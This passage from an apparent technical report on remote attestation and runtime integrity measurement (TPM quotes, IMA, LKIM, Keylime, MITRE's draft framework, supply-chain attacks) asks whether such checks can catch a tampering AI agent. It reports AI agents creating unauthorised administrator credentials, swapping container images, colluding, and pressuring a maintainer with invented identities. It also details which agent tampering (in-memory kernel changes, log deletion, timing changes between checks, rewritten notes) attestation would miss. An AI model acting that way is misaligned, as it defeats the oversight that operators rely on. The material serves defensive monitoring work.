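- The first code was sound and measured the firmware correctly.
- Each approved stage measures everything important in the next stage before running it.
- The TPM is attached to the server in question, and has no flaw that would let an agent reset its PCRs or copy its key.
- The hash function and the signature algorithm are still secure.
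- The reference values are the correct ones for the software the company wants to run.

The reasoning then follows the induction that Arbaugh and Farber described in 1997, from the first code up to the kernel.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the quote identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The Trusted Computing Group writes that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. The quote also doesn't cover anything that happened to the kernel after it started.

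### The test server after the agent's changes

On the test server described earlier, the agent replaced a monitoring program, altered the running kernel to hide a file and deleted log entries. Suppose the server has a physical TPM, started normally that morning and takes no measurements after the kernel has started. The agent might also alter the kernel file on disk so that the hiding survives a restart, and the table includes this as a fourth change.

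| Change | Quote while the server keeps running | Quote after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program replaced on disk | Matches | Matches |
| Kernel altered in memory | Matches | Matches, because the change is gone |
| Log entries deleted | Matches | Matches |
| Kernel file on disk altered | Matches | Does not match |

A quote requested right after the agent finishes shows none of these changes, because the PCRs still hold the measurements from that morning's boot. It can show only tampering that was already in place at that boot. If the agent had altered the kernel file the day before, the first quote of the morning would have failed verification.

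A restart exposes the altered kernel file, because the bootloader measures the file before running it. Secure Boot might also refuse to start it. Restarting clears the change in memory, so the approved kernel can no longer hide the file, but this destroys the evidence of how the agent hid it. An administrator who suspects tampering should save a copy of the memory before restarting. The agent could also have changed an ordinary program that runs after the kernel starts, so that the program alters the running kernel again after each restart. The start-up measurements do not include that program, so the quote would still match.

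The replaced monitor never affects these PCRs, because it is an ordinary file that the operating system opens later. A restart can still help the administrator find it. If the quote matches and no later program has altered the kernel again, the administrator can hash the monitor and get a correct result. Starting from a separate clean disk is safer. In either case, the verifier can confirm the restart by checking the TPM's reset count, which would not have changed if the agent had faked the restart.

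A quote of the start-up state will not reveal the deleted log entries, because they were not part of the software that started the server and the TPM received no measurement of them.

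## Can measurement continue while the system runs?

Measurement can continue after start-up in two main ways. The kernel can hash each program before running it and add the hash to a list that the TPM protects, or a separate tool can repeatedly examine the kernel's memory. The list is a lasting record of the programs that ran, but it does not cover changes made in memory. Memory checks cover those changes, but they can miss one that an agent makes and reverses between two checks.

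### Hashing programs before they run

Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM extended measured boot from the kernel to ordinary programs, adding fewer than 5,000 lines of code to Linux (*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, 2004). The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) entered the standard kernel with version 2.6.30, according to the Linux-IMA Wiki.

In the 2004 design, the kernel takes a measurement on three occasions:

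- It is about to load a file into memory as executable code. This covers programs and the shared libraries they use.
- It is about to add a module to itself.
- A program requests the measurement of a file it is about to read.

The kernel cannot distinguish a script from any other file that a program reads, so the program has to request the measurement. Sailer and colleagues changed bash, a common command shell, to request a measurement of every script and configuration file before using it.

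Each measurement is a hash of the file's complete contents. The kernel adds the hash to an ordered list in its own memory and extends a PCR with it before the new code can run. A verifier replays the list as it does the boot event log, so it can detect whether malicious code has edited the list. The first entry summarises the boot measurements, so the list continues the chain that began at power-on.

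To save time, the kernel hashes a measured file again only if something may have written to it. It adds an entry to the measurement list only when the hash is new. The list therefore shows which files have run since the last restart, but not when or how often each one ran. Sailer and colleagues found about 250 entries on a typical web server and 500 to 600 on a desktop after a week.

In a test of the system, a popular Linux rootkit called lrk5 replaced syslogd, the program that writes the system log. The original syslogd was entry 110 in the measurement list. After the attack, a second hash for syslogd appeared as entry 525.

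IMA would expose the replaced monitor on the test server in the same way. When the server next started the monitor, the kernel would add the false version's hash to the list. Even if the agent restored the approved monitor a minute later, that hash would stay in the list until the server rebooted.

A file checker such as Tripwire, by contrast, finds only what is on the disk when it runs and can't tell which files a program uses. Sailer and colleagues give the example of the Apache web server, which accepts an option to load a different configuration file. The standard file could match its approved hash while Apache used another one.

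The agent's other two changes, deleting log entries and altering the kernel, are harder for IMA to detect. Deletions are harder because a log has no expected hash to compare against. For the kernel, the researchers assumed that code changes only when the kernel loads or unloads modules. IMA's measurement list may include the program or module that the agent used to alter the kernel, but IMA does not measure the kernel's memory afterwards. An altered kernel might also measure later programs incorrectly.

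Scripts are another weak point, because AI agents write and run so many of them. If an interpreter does not request measurements, the list will contain the interpreter, an approved program, but not the script. Sailer and colleagues modified only bash and expected to need more help from application programmers for languages such as Perl and Java.

### Recording or refusing

IMA, as first designed, never stops a program, so the false monitor runs and a verifier finds out later. Sailer and colleagues noted that if an administrator gave the kernel a set of approved hashes in advance, the same code could be used to refuse to load anything else. Developers submitted an extension of this kind, IMA-appraisal, around the time of Linux 2.6.36.

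As with Secure Boot, an outside party still needs evidence that the blocking was enabled. The server's owner may also allow hashes that someone else who relies on the server would reject.

The 2004 system also responded to actions that might make its measurements wrong, such as a program writing to a measured file while another program still had it open, or a program opening the disk or the kernel's memory directly. The kernel allowed these actions but extended the PCR with a random value, which it then discarded. After that, no list could match the PCR, so the server failed every attestation until it restarted. The researchers saw this only after malicious or very unusual behaviour.

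### Checking the list from another machine

Keylime is an open-source service that repeatedly checks IMA's evidence for a group of servers. As Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains, a small client program on each server sends the boot log, the IMA list and a quote to a verifier elsewhere. The verifier checks these against its policy for that server. If a check fails, the administrator's other systems can raise an alarm, reject the server's credentials or withhold the key to its encrypted data.

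The kernel writes the IMA list, so the verifier can rely on that list only if the boot log shows that the server started an approved kernel. The verifier does not need to trust the client program, because replaying the logs would reveal if an agent had changed any existing entry on the way to the verifier.

The TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement. A program with enough access can therefore add a false entry to the end of the IMA list, and the verifier cannot tell it from a genuine one. Adding an entry does not remove the hash of the false monitor, which remains earlier in the list. But because later entries can be false, an approved hash in the list does not prove that the approved file is in place now. Keylime warns against relying on the list to guarantee any file's current state.

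### Measuring the live kernel

To find changes in the kernel's memory, a tool needs a description of what that memory should contain. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed with the US National Security Agency's research directorate.

LKIM first computes a baseline from the kernel's file on disk. If that file is the approved one, LKIM, unlike Copilot, would not accept a rootkit already in memory as normal. Linux rewrites parts of its own code to suit the processor and other hardware, so LKIM has to simulate these changes to predict the correct contents of memory.

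LKIM also needs the memory address where the kernel loaded each module, which only the running kernel can provide. LKIM can safely use the addresses the kernel reports even if the kernel is compromised, because a false address would produce a baseline that doesn't match the measurement, and the comparison would fail.

LKIM then takes the measurement, starting from a few known addresses and following the links between pieces of data. In a simplified example from Pendergrass and McGill, the record for a file system is at address 0x1234. That record has a pointer at byte 4 to the record for the first file. Each file's record has a pointer at byte 4 to the next file and a pointer at byte 8 to the code for reading the file. LKIM follows such pointers until it finds nothing new, which produces a map of the data and its connections.

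Finally, LKIM compares the map with the baseline and a set of rules. All code in memory must match code in the baseline. Pointers to functions must lead to valid code. Every process waiting to run must descend from the first process the system started. The rules also cover data the kernel created after start-up, for which no hash could exist in advance.

If the agent on the test server hid its file by changing the kernel's code or redirecting the kernel to other code, LKIM should find the change. It would be less likely to find a change to ordinary data that broke none of LKIM's rules. Pendergrass and McGill say LKIM can detect a wide range of "long-lived" changes in memory, but it may miss shorter-lived ones because each measurement covers only one moment.

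LKIM normally runs in a separate virtual machine and reads the suspect kernel's memory through the hypervisor. It can also run on the kernel it is measuring, which suits older systems, but a sophisticated rootkit could then falsify what LKIM reads. Because LKIM stores the map and not just a hash, analysts who learn of a new kind of attack can apply a new rule to old measurements and find when the attack first appeared.

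### Costs and false alarms

IMA adds little delay once a system has settled down. In the 2004 tests, more than 99.9% of checks were on files the kernel had already measured, and each of these took 0.08 microseconds. Recording a new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, mostly because the TPM is slow. Adding 600 new entries in a week would therefore take a little over 3 seconds, plus the time to hash the files, which the test computer did at about 80 megabytes per second.

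A typical LKIM measurement takes 3 seconds. Pendergrass and McGill report that people using desktop computers barely notice it, but that systems with less capacity to spare may need a faster version.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) is a module that checks the kernel from inside while it runs. Its developers have tested it on kernels from version 3.10 to 7.0. CIQ's *LKRG 1.0* reports that an earlier version, 0.8, slowed a set of 58 benchmarks by about 2.5% on average, though some slowed much more and others not at all. LKRG is easy to install, but as with other detectors inside the kernel, an attacker who compromises the kernel may be able to disable or bypass it.

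False alarms are a bigger practical problem than speed, and ordinary software updates are a main cause. IMA's verifier rejects any new version whose hash nobody has registered. LKIM depends on an exact description of the kernel's data, so an update can cause false alarms there too. Its developers put each kernel's details in a configuration file, which administrators have to replace whenever they update the kernel. Experts still had to write many of the rules by hand.

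Neither Sailer and colleagues nor Pendergrass and McGill give a false-alarm rate. A single figure would mean little, because the number of alarms depends on how well an organisation coordinates its updates. If an administrator updates one library on 200 servers, all 200 will fail their next check unless the administrator has already registered the library's new hash.

Keeping registered hashes up to date is harder when AI agents work as programmers. Sailer and colleagues concluded that their measurement method was practical for "non-development systems", where few executable files change. An agent that compiles code constantly produces new executable files whose hashes nobody can register in advance. A company could let the agent build software in a sandbox and apply strict measurement only to the host, where programs change less often.

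### The time between checking and use

A check shows the state of a system when the check took place, but people rely on the result later. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. Suppose a tool checks the test server's kernel at the start of every minute, and the agent alters the kernel in one of three ways:

| Duration of the change | Result of the 12:01:00 check |
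|---|---|
| From 12:00:10 until the next restart | Found after 50 seconds |
| From 12:00:10 to 12:00:50 | Missed |
| From 12:00:40 to 12:01:20 | Found after 20 seconds |

The final two changes each last 40 seconds and differ only in timing. Checking every 30 seconds would catch every change of that length. But LKIM takes 3 seconds per measurement, so it would run 10% of the time instead of 5%.

No interval between measurements is short enough for every case. Pendergrass and McGill point out that an intruder may need only microseconds to steal a cryptographic key, so in some sense "any window is too long." They recommend measuring again whenever a server requests access to something important, so that the decision to grant it at least depends on recent evidence.

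The IMA list is better for detecting a program that runs briefly. If the false monitor ran only from 12:00:10 to 12:00:50, its hash would still be in the list at 12:01:00. The verifier would detect it then, though too late to prevent any harm in those 40 seconds.

Sailer and colleagues used this property to protect a single transaction, such as an online purchase. The customer's computer requests the server's list before and after the purchase. If the second list begins with the entire first list, and a counter shows that the server has not restarted, any program loaded in between must appear among the new entries.

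De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, gave what they believe is the first formal treatment of the problem. They studied very small devices, such as electricity sensors, with about 64 kilobytes of memory. In ordinary attestation, the verifier sends such a device a random challenge, and protected code on the device returns

H = MAC(K, challenge || memory)

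MAC combines data with a secret key, K, to produce a short code that nobody can forge without the key. The verifier computes the same code from the approved memory contents and compares it with the device's code. Malware can pass this test by erasing itself just before the measurement. It can do this without knowing the schedule, because it can watch the channel that carries the verifier's request to the device.

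De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define security against this attack as a game between an adversary and the attestation system. Roughly, the system is secure if malware cannot hide that it was present between two attestations, even if it has since removed itself. They argue that having the device measure itself more often does not meet this definition and could leave the device little time for its real work.

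RATA adds a small piece of hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed. Software cannot alter the record, and the MAC covers it along with the rest of the memory. Suppose a device passed attestation at 12:00:00, and malware installed itself at 12:00:10 and restored the original program at 12:00:50. At 12:01:00 the memory is correct again, but the record shows a change at 12:00:50, so the verifier can tell that the memory changed after the last check. The verifier can ignore changes that match an update it ordered.

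One version of RATA needs a secure clock, and the other instead requires the device to confirm that each request comes from the real verifier. The researchers proved that both designs meet their definition and used automated tools to check that the implementation follows the design. RATA can also make attestation faster, because a device whose memory has not changed usually does not need to hash all of it again.

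This solution would be hard to transfer to a server. The small devices run code only from program memory, which rarely changes, so any unexpected write is suspicious. A server constantly loads new code, and Linux even rewrites its own code, so the last recorded change would be only moments old at every check. The record would also miss rootkits that change only data, such as FU.

### The order of measurements

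A system can have several tools that check one another, and the order of the checks affects how easily an intruder can evade them. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, analyses a company that admits a computer to its network only after a virus scan. He writes ms(a, b) when component a measures component b, and his example has five measurements:

- ms(rtm, A1) and ms(rtm, A2): during start-up, the root of trust for measurement checks two tools, A1 and A2.
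- ms(A1, vc): A1 checks the virus checker.
- ms(A2, ker): A2 checks the kernel.
- ms(vc, sys): the virus checker scans the rest of the system.

The scan should come last. Suppose A1 checks the virus checker at 12:00:00, A2 checks the kernel at 12:00:05 and the scan starts at 12:00:10. To make the virus checker ignore some malware, an intruder has to alter it after 12:00:00, because A1 would have found an earlier change. If the scan runs before A1's check instead, the intruder could have altered the virus checker weeks earlier and would only have to restore it before A1 checks it. Rowe suggests that restoring a component quickly may be easier than corrupting it quickly.

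His general result uses two relations. M(a, b) means that a can measure b, and C(a, b) means that a helps to provide a clean environment in which b can run, as a kernel does for a program. The immediate dependencies of a component o are its measurers and whatever those measurers need for a clean environment:

D1(o) = M⁻¹(o) ∪ C⁻¹(M⁻¹(o))

M⁻¹(o) is the set of components that can measure o, and C⁻¹ works in the same way. Applying the rule again to every member of D1(o) gives the next layer down, D2(o), and so on. If the only environment that matters in the example is the one the kernel provides for the virus checker, the layers are

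D1(sys) = {vc, ker}

D2(sys) = {A1, A2}

D3(sys) = {rtm}

Rowe proves that if a system measures deeper components before shallower ones, an adversary can corrupt a component without detection only by corrupting one of its immediate dependencies recently (after that dependency passed its own check) or by corrupting something deeper. In the example, the intruder must alter the virus checker or the kernel in the few seconds before the scan, or compromise A1, A2 or the root of trust.

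The proof allows the adversary to corrupt and repair any component at any time, but it depends on several assumptions. A chain of measurers must connect every component to the root of trust. No component may depend on itself, directly or through others. And a sound measurer in a sound environment must report its target's state accurately.

These assumptions exclude some common arrangements. When LKIM runs on the kernel it measures, the kernel also provides LKIM's environment, so each depends on the other. Moving LKIM to a separate virtual machine removes this circular dependency. The assumption that reports are accurate is also strong, since real tools miss some kinds of change.

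The result does not establish how hard recent tampering is. A human intruder may struggle to alter a virus checker within ten seconds of its last check. An AI agent that can run commands quickly, or prepare them in advance, might find this much easier, so protection against agents comes more from the deeper components than from the short interval.

The verifier also needs evidence that the measurements happened in the right order. A PCR preserves the order of the measurements it receives, but a quote of several PCRs does not show which of them changed first. Rowe proposes a way to combine measurements in the TPM so that the quote also reflects the order across PCRs. If the quote shows no problem, either the order was correct or the adversary again had to corrupt a component recently or corrupt a deep one.

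Evidence can also change on its way to the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives an example in which a tool measures a virus checker and hands the result to the virus checker to pass on. If the virus checker is corrupt, it can replace the bad result with a good one, even though the measurement was accurate and came first. Sending the result by another route would keep the virus checker from altering it.

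### MITRE's draft framework

Some of this research has begun to appear in proposals for everyday use. In May 2026, the research organisation MITRE and two companies published a draft for public comment, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). Rowe is one of its authors. It covers confidential virtual machines and similar protected environments, and divides the evidence into three layers:

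| Layer | What it should establish | Examples of evidence | Main time of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware protection is genuine and the firmware is approved | Signed hardware report, boot measurements | Start-up |
| Image | The software is what the owner intended to run | Hashes and signatures of container images, IMA list | Start-up and container changes |
| Runtime | The system is still sound and behaving as expected | Hashes of kernel tables, loaded modules, new processes, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

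If any layer fails, the overall result is a failure, and other systems should then withdraw the machine's access. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it. The part of the runtime layer that watches programs can also return an alert, which leaves access in place while operators learn what normal behaviour looks like.

In the image layer, the platform's supplier sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software. The customer's administrators cannot override these values, which protects against people with valid credentials who try to approve their own tampering. An AI agent with an administrator's credentials would face the same restriction, so on the test server it could not approve its false monitor if the monitor belonged to the supplier's part of the system.

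The interval between runtime checks is adjustable, and an outside party should be able to request an extra check at any time. The draft recommends treating a machine as failed if it hasn't reported for two intervals, or 120 seconds by default. It also suggests that credentials last no longer than two or three intervals. Suppose a machine passes at 12:00:00 and receives a credential that lasts 180 seconds. If the machine fails at 12:01:00 but nobody revokes the credential, an agent could use it for another two minutes.

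The draft puts the appraiser, which compares evidence with reference values, inside the protected environment or next to it. Only a signed verdict goes to outside parties. This keeps the customer's data private and avoids sending gigabytes of memory over the network, but outside parties must then trust the appraiser. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false verdicts, and they recommend measuring its settings.

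The appraiser's location matters too. The draft allows it to run at a higher hardware privilege level than the operating system, as the monitor in 00SEVen does, or as a container beside the workload. If it runs as a container, an agent that controls the shared kernel might be able to falsify the verdict.

The required kernel checks cover the system call table and several other fixed structures, but Linux's own tracing features can redirect a kernel function without changing any of them. Suppliers should check for such redirection or disclose that they don't. Monitoring programs and connections will miss an adversary that stays within the expected pattern or hides data inside permitted traffic. The expected pattern may have to be broad for an AI agent whose normal work is varied.

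Spina and colleagues also list risks that remain even if every layer works. The host can shut the machine down or cut it off from the network. Flaws in the processor may leak secrets to other software on the same hardware, and someone with physical access may attack the chip. Programs can still contain bugs, since the framework aims to detect the consequences of an attack and not the flaw that allowed it. An attack that changes only data, such as a setting that marks a user as an administrator, may produce no signal.

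## Which harmful changes would still pass attestation?

A server could be doing harm even if its measurements are all accurate and recent and every hash matches an approved one. Its approved software might be faulty or malicious, or an agent might have changed data that has no approved hash.

### Identity and behaviour

People usually want to know whether another computer is in an "intended operating state", as Birkholz and colleagues put it, but a hash only identifies the exact program that the computer loaded. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that any conclusion about the program's behaviour rests on trust in its supplier. A program with a matching hash can have bugs or be malicious. Lee-Thorp (2010) adds in *Attestation in Trusted Computing* that suppliers don't guarantee how their products will behave, and usually disclaim responsibility for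 it in their licence terms.

An agent can also do harm with legitimate programs. The agent on the test server could have deleted the log entries with tools that came with the operating system. Those tools would have approved hashes, and administrators use them every day.

An experiment with AI agents shows that confirming which code is running doesn't confirm how it will behave. Someone who uses an AI agent online can't normally tell whether its developer really runs the advertised safety filter, or guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the guardrail in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. For each reply, the cloud platform signs a statement that identifies the guardrail's code and contains a hash of the user's message and the reply. When the researchers simulated cheating, verification caught all 10 changes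 to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the reply.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable. Jin and colleagues tried two, including Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard dataset, and 41% of its warnings were about safe examples. A user could therefore receive a valid proof along with an unsafe reply. The researchers warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

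### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Hashes are also hard to manage, because harmless updates change them. Haldar and colleagues observe that users may install any subset of a program's patches. With 20 optional patches, a program has 2^20 (about a million) possible versions, and a verifier would need an approved hash for each.

An alternative proposal, called semantic attestation, checks what a program does. The program runs inside a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs. Unlike the virtual machines discussed so far, this kind does not imitate a whole computer. It can analyse the program's code and monitor what it does. An outside party sends the language virtual machine a test, and it returns a signed result.

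Haldar and colleagues tried this on a simple file-sharing network, in which computers normally accept whatever the others report. They checked that a computer announcing a network address was at that address, and that a computer offering a file had it. The checks caused no measurable slowdown. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without them.

These rules were narrow enough for a program to test. The researchers acknowledged that few methods existed for analysing the broader properties an outside party might care about. They also still needed hashes of the language virtual machine and its standard libraries, since altered versions could return false results. LKIM's rules for kernel memory are similarly narrow, and LKIM also depends on something else to show that it is sound.

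Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also from 2004, instead proposed that a computer prove it had a required property without revealing its software. They worried that a company that could see exactly which software its customers ran might refuse to serve those who used Linux.

Ideally, the computer's security hardware would work out the properties for itself, but Sadeghi and Stüble judged this difficult, if not impossible. They relied instead on a third party that evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate:

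certificate = Sign(sk; S, P)

A third party signs a certificate stating that a measured configuration, S, has a property, P, such as strict separation between the system's processes. The outside party checking the system needs proof that the TPM reports S, that the certificate links the same S to P, and that P is the property it asked for. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested using zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish all this without disclosing S.

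Both sides have to trust the third party completely. If it certifies a kernel that hides files, that kernel will pass. The third party also has to withdraw certificates whenever somebody discovers a relevant flaw. Certificates could expire quickly instead, but Sadeghi and Stüble found this unsatisfying.

Lee-Thorp argues that the proposal only moves the work to the certifier, which would bear significant cost and liability for no obvious business benefit. Even the smallest change to one component would invalidate a certificate for the whole configuration. Certifying components separately would avoid this, but he doubts that such certificates would mean much, because vulnerabilities often arise from combinations of weaknesses.

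*Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) removes the certifier. The computer and the outside party agree in advance on a set of acceptable configurations, and the computer proves that its own is in the set without revealing which one it is. But as Lee-Thorp points out, the outside party must then predict acceptable hashes again, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

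### Data with no approved hash

Attestation works best for files that rarely change. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* recommends measuring programs, shared libraries and system configuration files, but not logs or databases.

One reason not to measure files that change constantly, such as logs, is the number of records they would add. A record in the measurement list can take 300 bytes, and a system may accumulate 100,000 of them, or about 30 megabytes. Constantly changing files could add millions more, and the verifier would have to process them all. Even if it could, it would have no approved hash to compare with a log's hash, and nobody can recover a file's contents from its hash, so the verifier would learn only that the log had changed.

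Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* describes a program that creates a list of approved hashes for the attestation tool Keylime. By default, the program leaves out ten directories, including those for temporary files and for data that programs change as they run. Red Hat notes that IMA, the kernel's measurement system, still measures files that Keylime ignores, so an investigator could look up their hashes later. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* includes a sample policy that stops the kernel from measuring logs, temporary files and container file systems at all.

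| What an agent might change | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Programs, shared libraries and kernel modules | IMA measures them, and the verifier looks for approved hashes |
| System configuration files | The IMA documentation recommends measuring them |
| Logs and databases | The IMA documentation advises against measuring them |
| Temporary and frequently changing files | Red Hat's tool leaves their usual directories out |
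| Files in containers | Keylime's sample policy skips them |
| An AI agent's saved notes | They have no approved hash if the agent keeps rewriting them |

Agents often work in containers. Under the sample policy, attestation could confirm that the host's programs were sound, but it would provide no evidence about what an agent had changed inside its container.

Measuring a configuration file may not show which running program used it. Lee-Thorp gives the example of two copies of a remote-login program that start with different configuration files. The measurement list would contain the program and both files, but it would not show which copy used which file.

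Attestation can also miss changes to user accounts and permissions. When agents at OpenAI created new administrator credentials in July 2026, they did not have to change any program. Accounts are usually stored in a file or database that changes with every legitimate new user, so there is no fixed hash to compare it with. Companies check accounts in other ways, such as regularly comparing them with a list of the people who should have access.

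An AI agent's behaviour also depends heavily on text, including its instructions and any notes it saves for later sessions. If an agent rewrote those notes, it might behave quite differently in the next session, although the harness and the model would still match their approved hashes. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's agent loads after the measurement, so the signed statement does not cover it. They chose this order to keep the developer's instructions private.

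### Who decides which hashes are approved

A verifier also depends on the people who maintain its rules. It judges evidence by an appraisal policy, typically with reference values and endorsements as additional input (Birkholz and Fossati, 2026). A mistake in any of these can lead the verifier to accept a harmful change.

The easiest way to produce reference values is to scan a machine that is already running. Keylime provides a script for this but describes it only as a starting point. If an agent has already replaced the monitoring program, the scan will add the false version to the approved list. Keylime recommends creating the list in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that is permanently isolated from the internet. The administrator should then sign the list's hash so that any change to the list on its way to other machines can be detected.

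If a supplier signs every file, the verifier needs only the supplier's public key, and updates don't require new hashes. However, Keylime warns that file signatures, unlike hashes, don't protect against someone renaming a file or replacing it with an older signed version. Secure Boot has the same gap, and Keylime notes that suppliers can't easily close it by revoking a signing key, because many computers would then fail to start.

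The policy must also cover unrecognised software, for which Lee-Thorp describes two unsatisfactory options. A verifier that accepts only known good software will reject legitimate programs missing from its list, while one that rejects only known bad software will accept anything new. The second option is especially weak against AI agents, which can write new programs.

Keylime's threat model excludes attacks that exploit poorly written policies, so administrators are responsible for writing good ones. The verifier also needs protection, because an agent that could change the verifier's policy would not need to hide its changes on the server. Red Hat's security advisory *RHSA-2026:2298* (2026) announced a fix for a critical Keylime flaw that allowed unauthorised administrative operations.

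### Harm that arrives as approved software

Even a well-kept list does not protect against software that was harmful before anyone approved it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a program that a computer can run, so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also added the same alterations to any new version of itself.

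The source code of both programs could then be clean. A programmer could read every line and find nothing wrong, but a compiler built from that source would still carry the alterations. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust. Attestation would also accept the altered compiler, because it would be the official one.

In 2020, intruders exploited the same gap between source code and finished program at SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Their malware, planted in the system that built Orion, replaced one source file during the build and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and released them between March and June. Up to 18,000 customers received one. US officials attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the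 intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

FireEye, a security company that was among the victims, discovered the operation that December. Its investigation began when staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar device to an employee's account.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, came from someone with legitimate authority to publish its releases. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and became a maintainer. Two releases in early 2024 contained the backdoor, which affected remote logins on some systems. Part of the code that installed it was in the release package but not in the public source repository.

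Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

Attestation would have accepted a server running either product, because the supplier itself had released the harmful version. A verifier that approved only the latest version would have rejected servers still running an older, clean one. Attestation records would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators could use them to identify which servers had run the harmful versions.

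### When AI agents write the code

An AI agent that writes a company's software already submits its changes through the approved channel. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from Anthropic's securities filing. According to the filing, each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

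If engineers spent as much time on code as they did in 2024, each line would now get about 2% of the attention it got then. Automated tests and AI reviewers can do some of the checking, but an AI reviewer may be another copy of the model that wrote the code. These figures suggest that people would have little time to notice if an agent inserted harmful code, though they are not evidence that Claude does so.

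Jia Tan had contributed to XZ Utils for about 17 months before first publishing a release. An agent at a company that relies on AI for programming may have much of the same access from its first day. Agents have also tried to get harmful code into other people's projects. One that AISI caught in July 2026 invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting its code, much as suspicious accounts had pressured the original maintainer of XZ Utils.

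Substituting a container image, as the agents at OpenAI did, is cruder than getting harmful code through normal review. Checking the image's hash could have exposed the substitution, but code that passed review would match the expected hash.

### Checks on the release process

A company can require someone other than the author to approve every release, and keep the signing key where the author can't use it. This prevents an agent from releasing its own code directly, but its value depends on the quality of the review. At SolarWinds, a reviewer would have seen clean source code, because the malware swapped in malicious code later. An AI reviewer might miss the same problems as the AI author, or cooperate with the author, as many agents at OpenAI cooperated with one another.

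Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a finished program matches its source code. Building the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the build process adds the current time. Developers can remove such differences so that anyone with the same source, tools and instructions produces an identical file. Several organisations can then build a release independently and compare hashes. An independent build of Orion from the clean source would not have matched the update SolarWinds published.

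This would have missed the XZ backdoor if everyone had started from the same release package. It would also miss Thompson's altered compiler if everyone used that compiler. David A. Wheeler published a way to detect such a compiler in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let c(X, s) be the program that results when compiler X compiles source code s. A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code and T is an independent compiler. The test is whether

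c(c(T, s), s) = A

The inner step uses T to build a new compiler from s. This compiler's bytes may differ from A's, because T translates code differently, but it should behave as s specifies. When it compiles s, the output should be identical to A if the builds are reproducible and A's developers built A from s using A itself. If the output differs from A, A may contain something that is not in its source. T can have flaws of its own, as long as it does not make the same hidden changes.

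Neither method detects harmful code that is openly in the source, where an agent working as a programmer could most easily put it.

Signed build records list the source code, instructions and build service used to produce a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that sets requirements for these records, requires at its third build level that the build service keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps that programmers define. An agent that controls those steps therefore cannot forge a record. Such a requirement might have drawn attention to the XZ releases, which Jia Tan had packaged personally. It would have been less useful at SolarWinds, where the intruders controlled the build system and its records might have listed the clean source.

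Suppliers can also list every release in a public log that they cannot change without being noticed. If customers accept only logged releases, neither the supplier nor an intruder can secretly send a special version to a few targets.

Apple combines such a log with attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a customer's own device. Apple logs the measurements of every production release, and a customer's iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so outside researchers can inspect what the servers run.

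Researchers may therefore have to wait before they can examine a release that is already in use. Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers have to study much of the software in its compiled form, which is slower and makes a subtle backdoor easier to miss. If an agent got harmful code through Apple's own review, the release would appear in the log and customers' devices would accept it. But the log entry would remain, and anyone who later found the harmful code could tell which releases had contained it.

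## Can the hardware that vouches for the system be deceived?

Attestation depends on hardware that keeps its signing keys secret and receives accurate measurements. Researchers have broken both conditions, and publicly sold malware has bypassed Secure Boot. How much each attack matters here depends on the access it requires, because an agent with root access can run any software on a server but normally cannot physically access the machine.

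### Keys that leaked from TPMs

A verifier trusts a quote because the private attestation key should never leave the TPM. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that some TPMs leaked such keys. The time these TPMs took to produce certain signatures varied slightly with secret numbers used in the calculation, so the researchers could work out the private key by timing thousands of signatures.

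| Attacker's access | TPM | Time to obtain the key |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Intel, built into the chipset | 4 minutes |
| Administrator | STMicroelectronics, separate chip | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel, built into the chipset | 18 minutes |
| Another computer on the local network | Intel, built into the chipset | About 5 hours |

In the network test, the key belonged to a server that used its TPM to identify itself to remote users, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. An agent with a stolen attestation key could sign a quote containing any PCR values, and the verifier's signature check would succeed.

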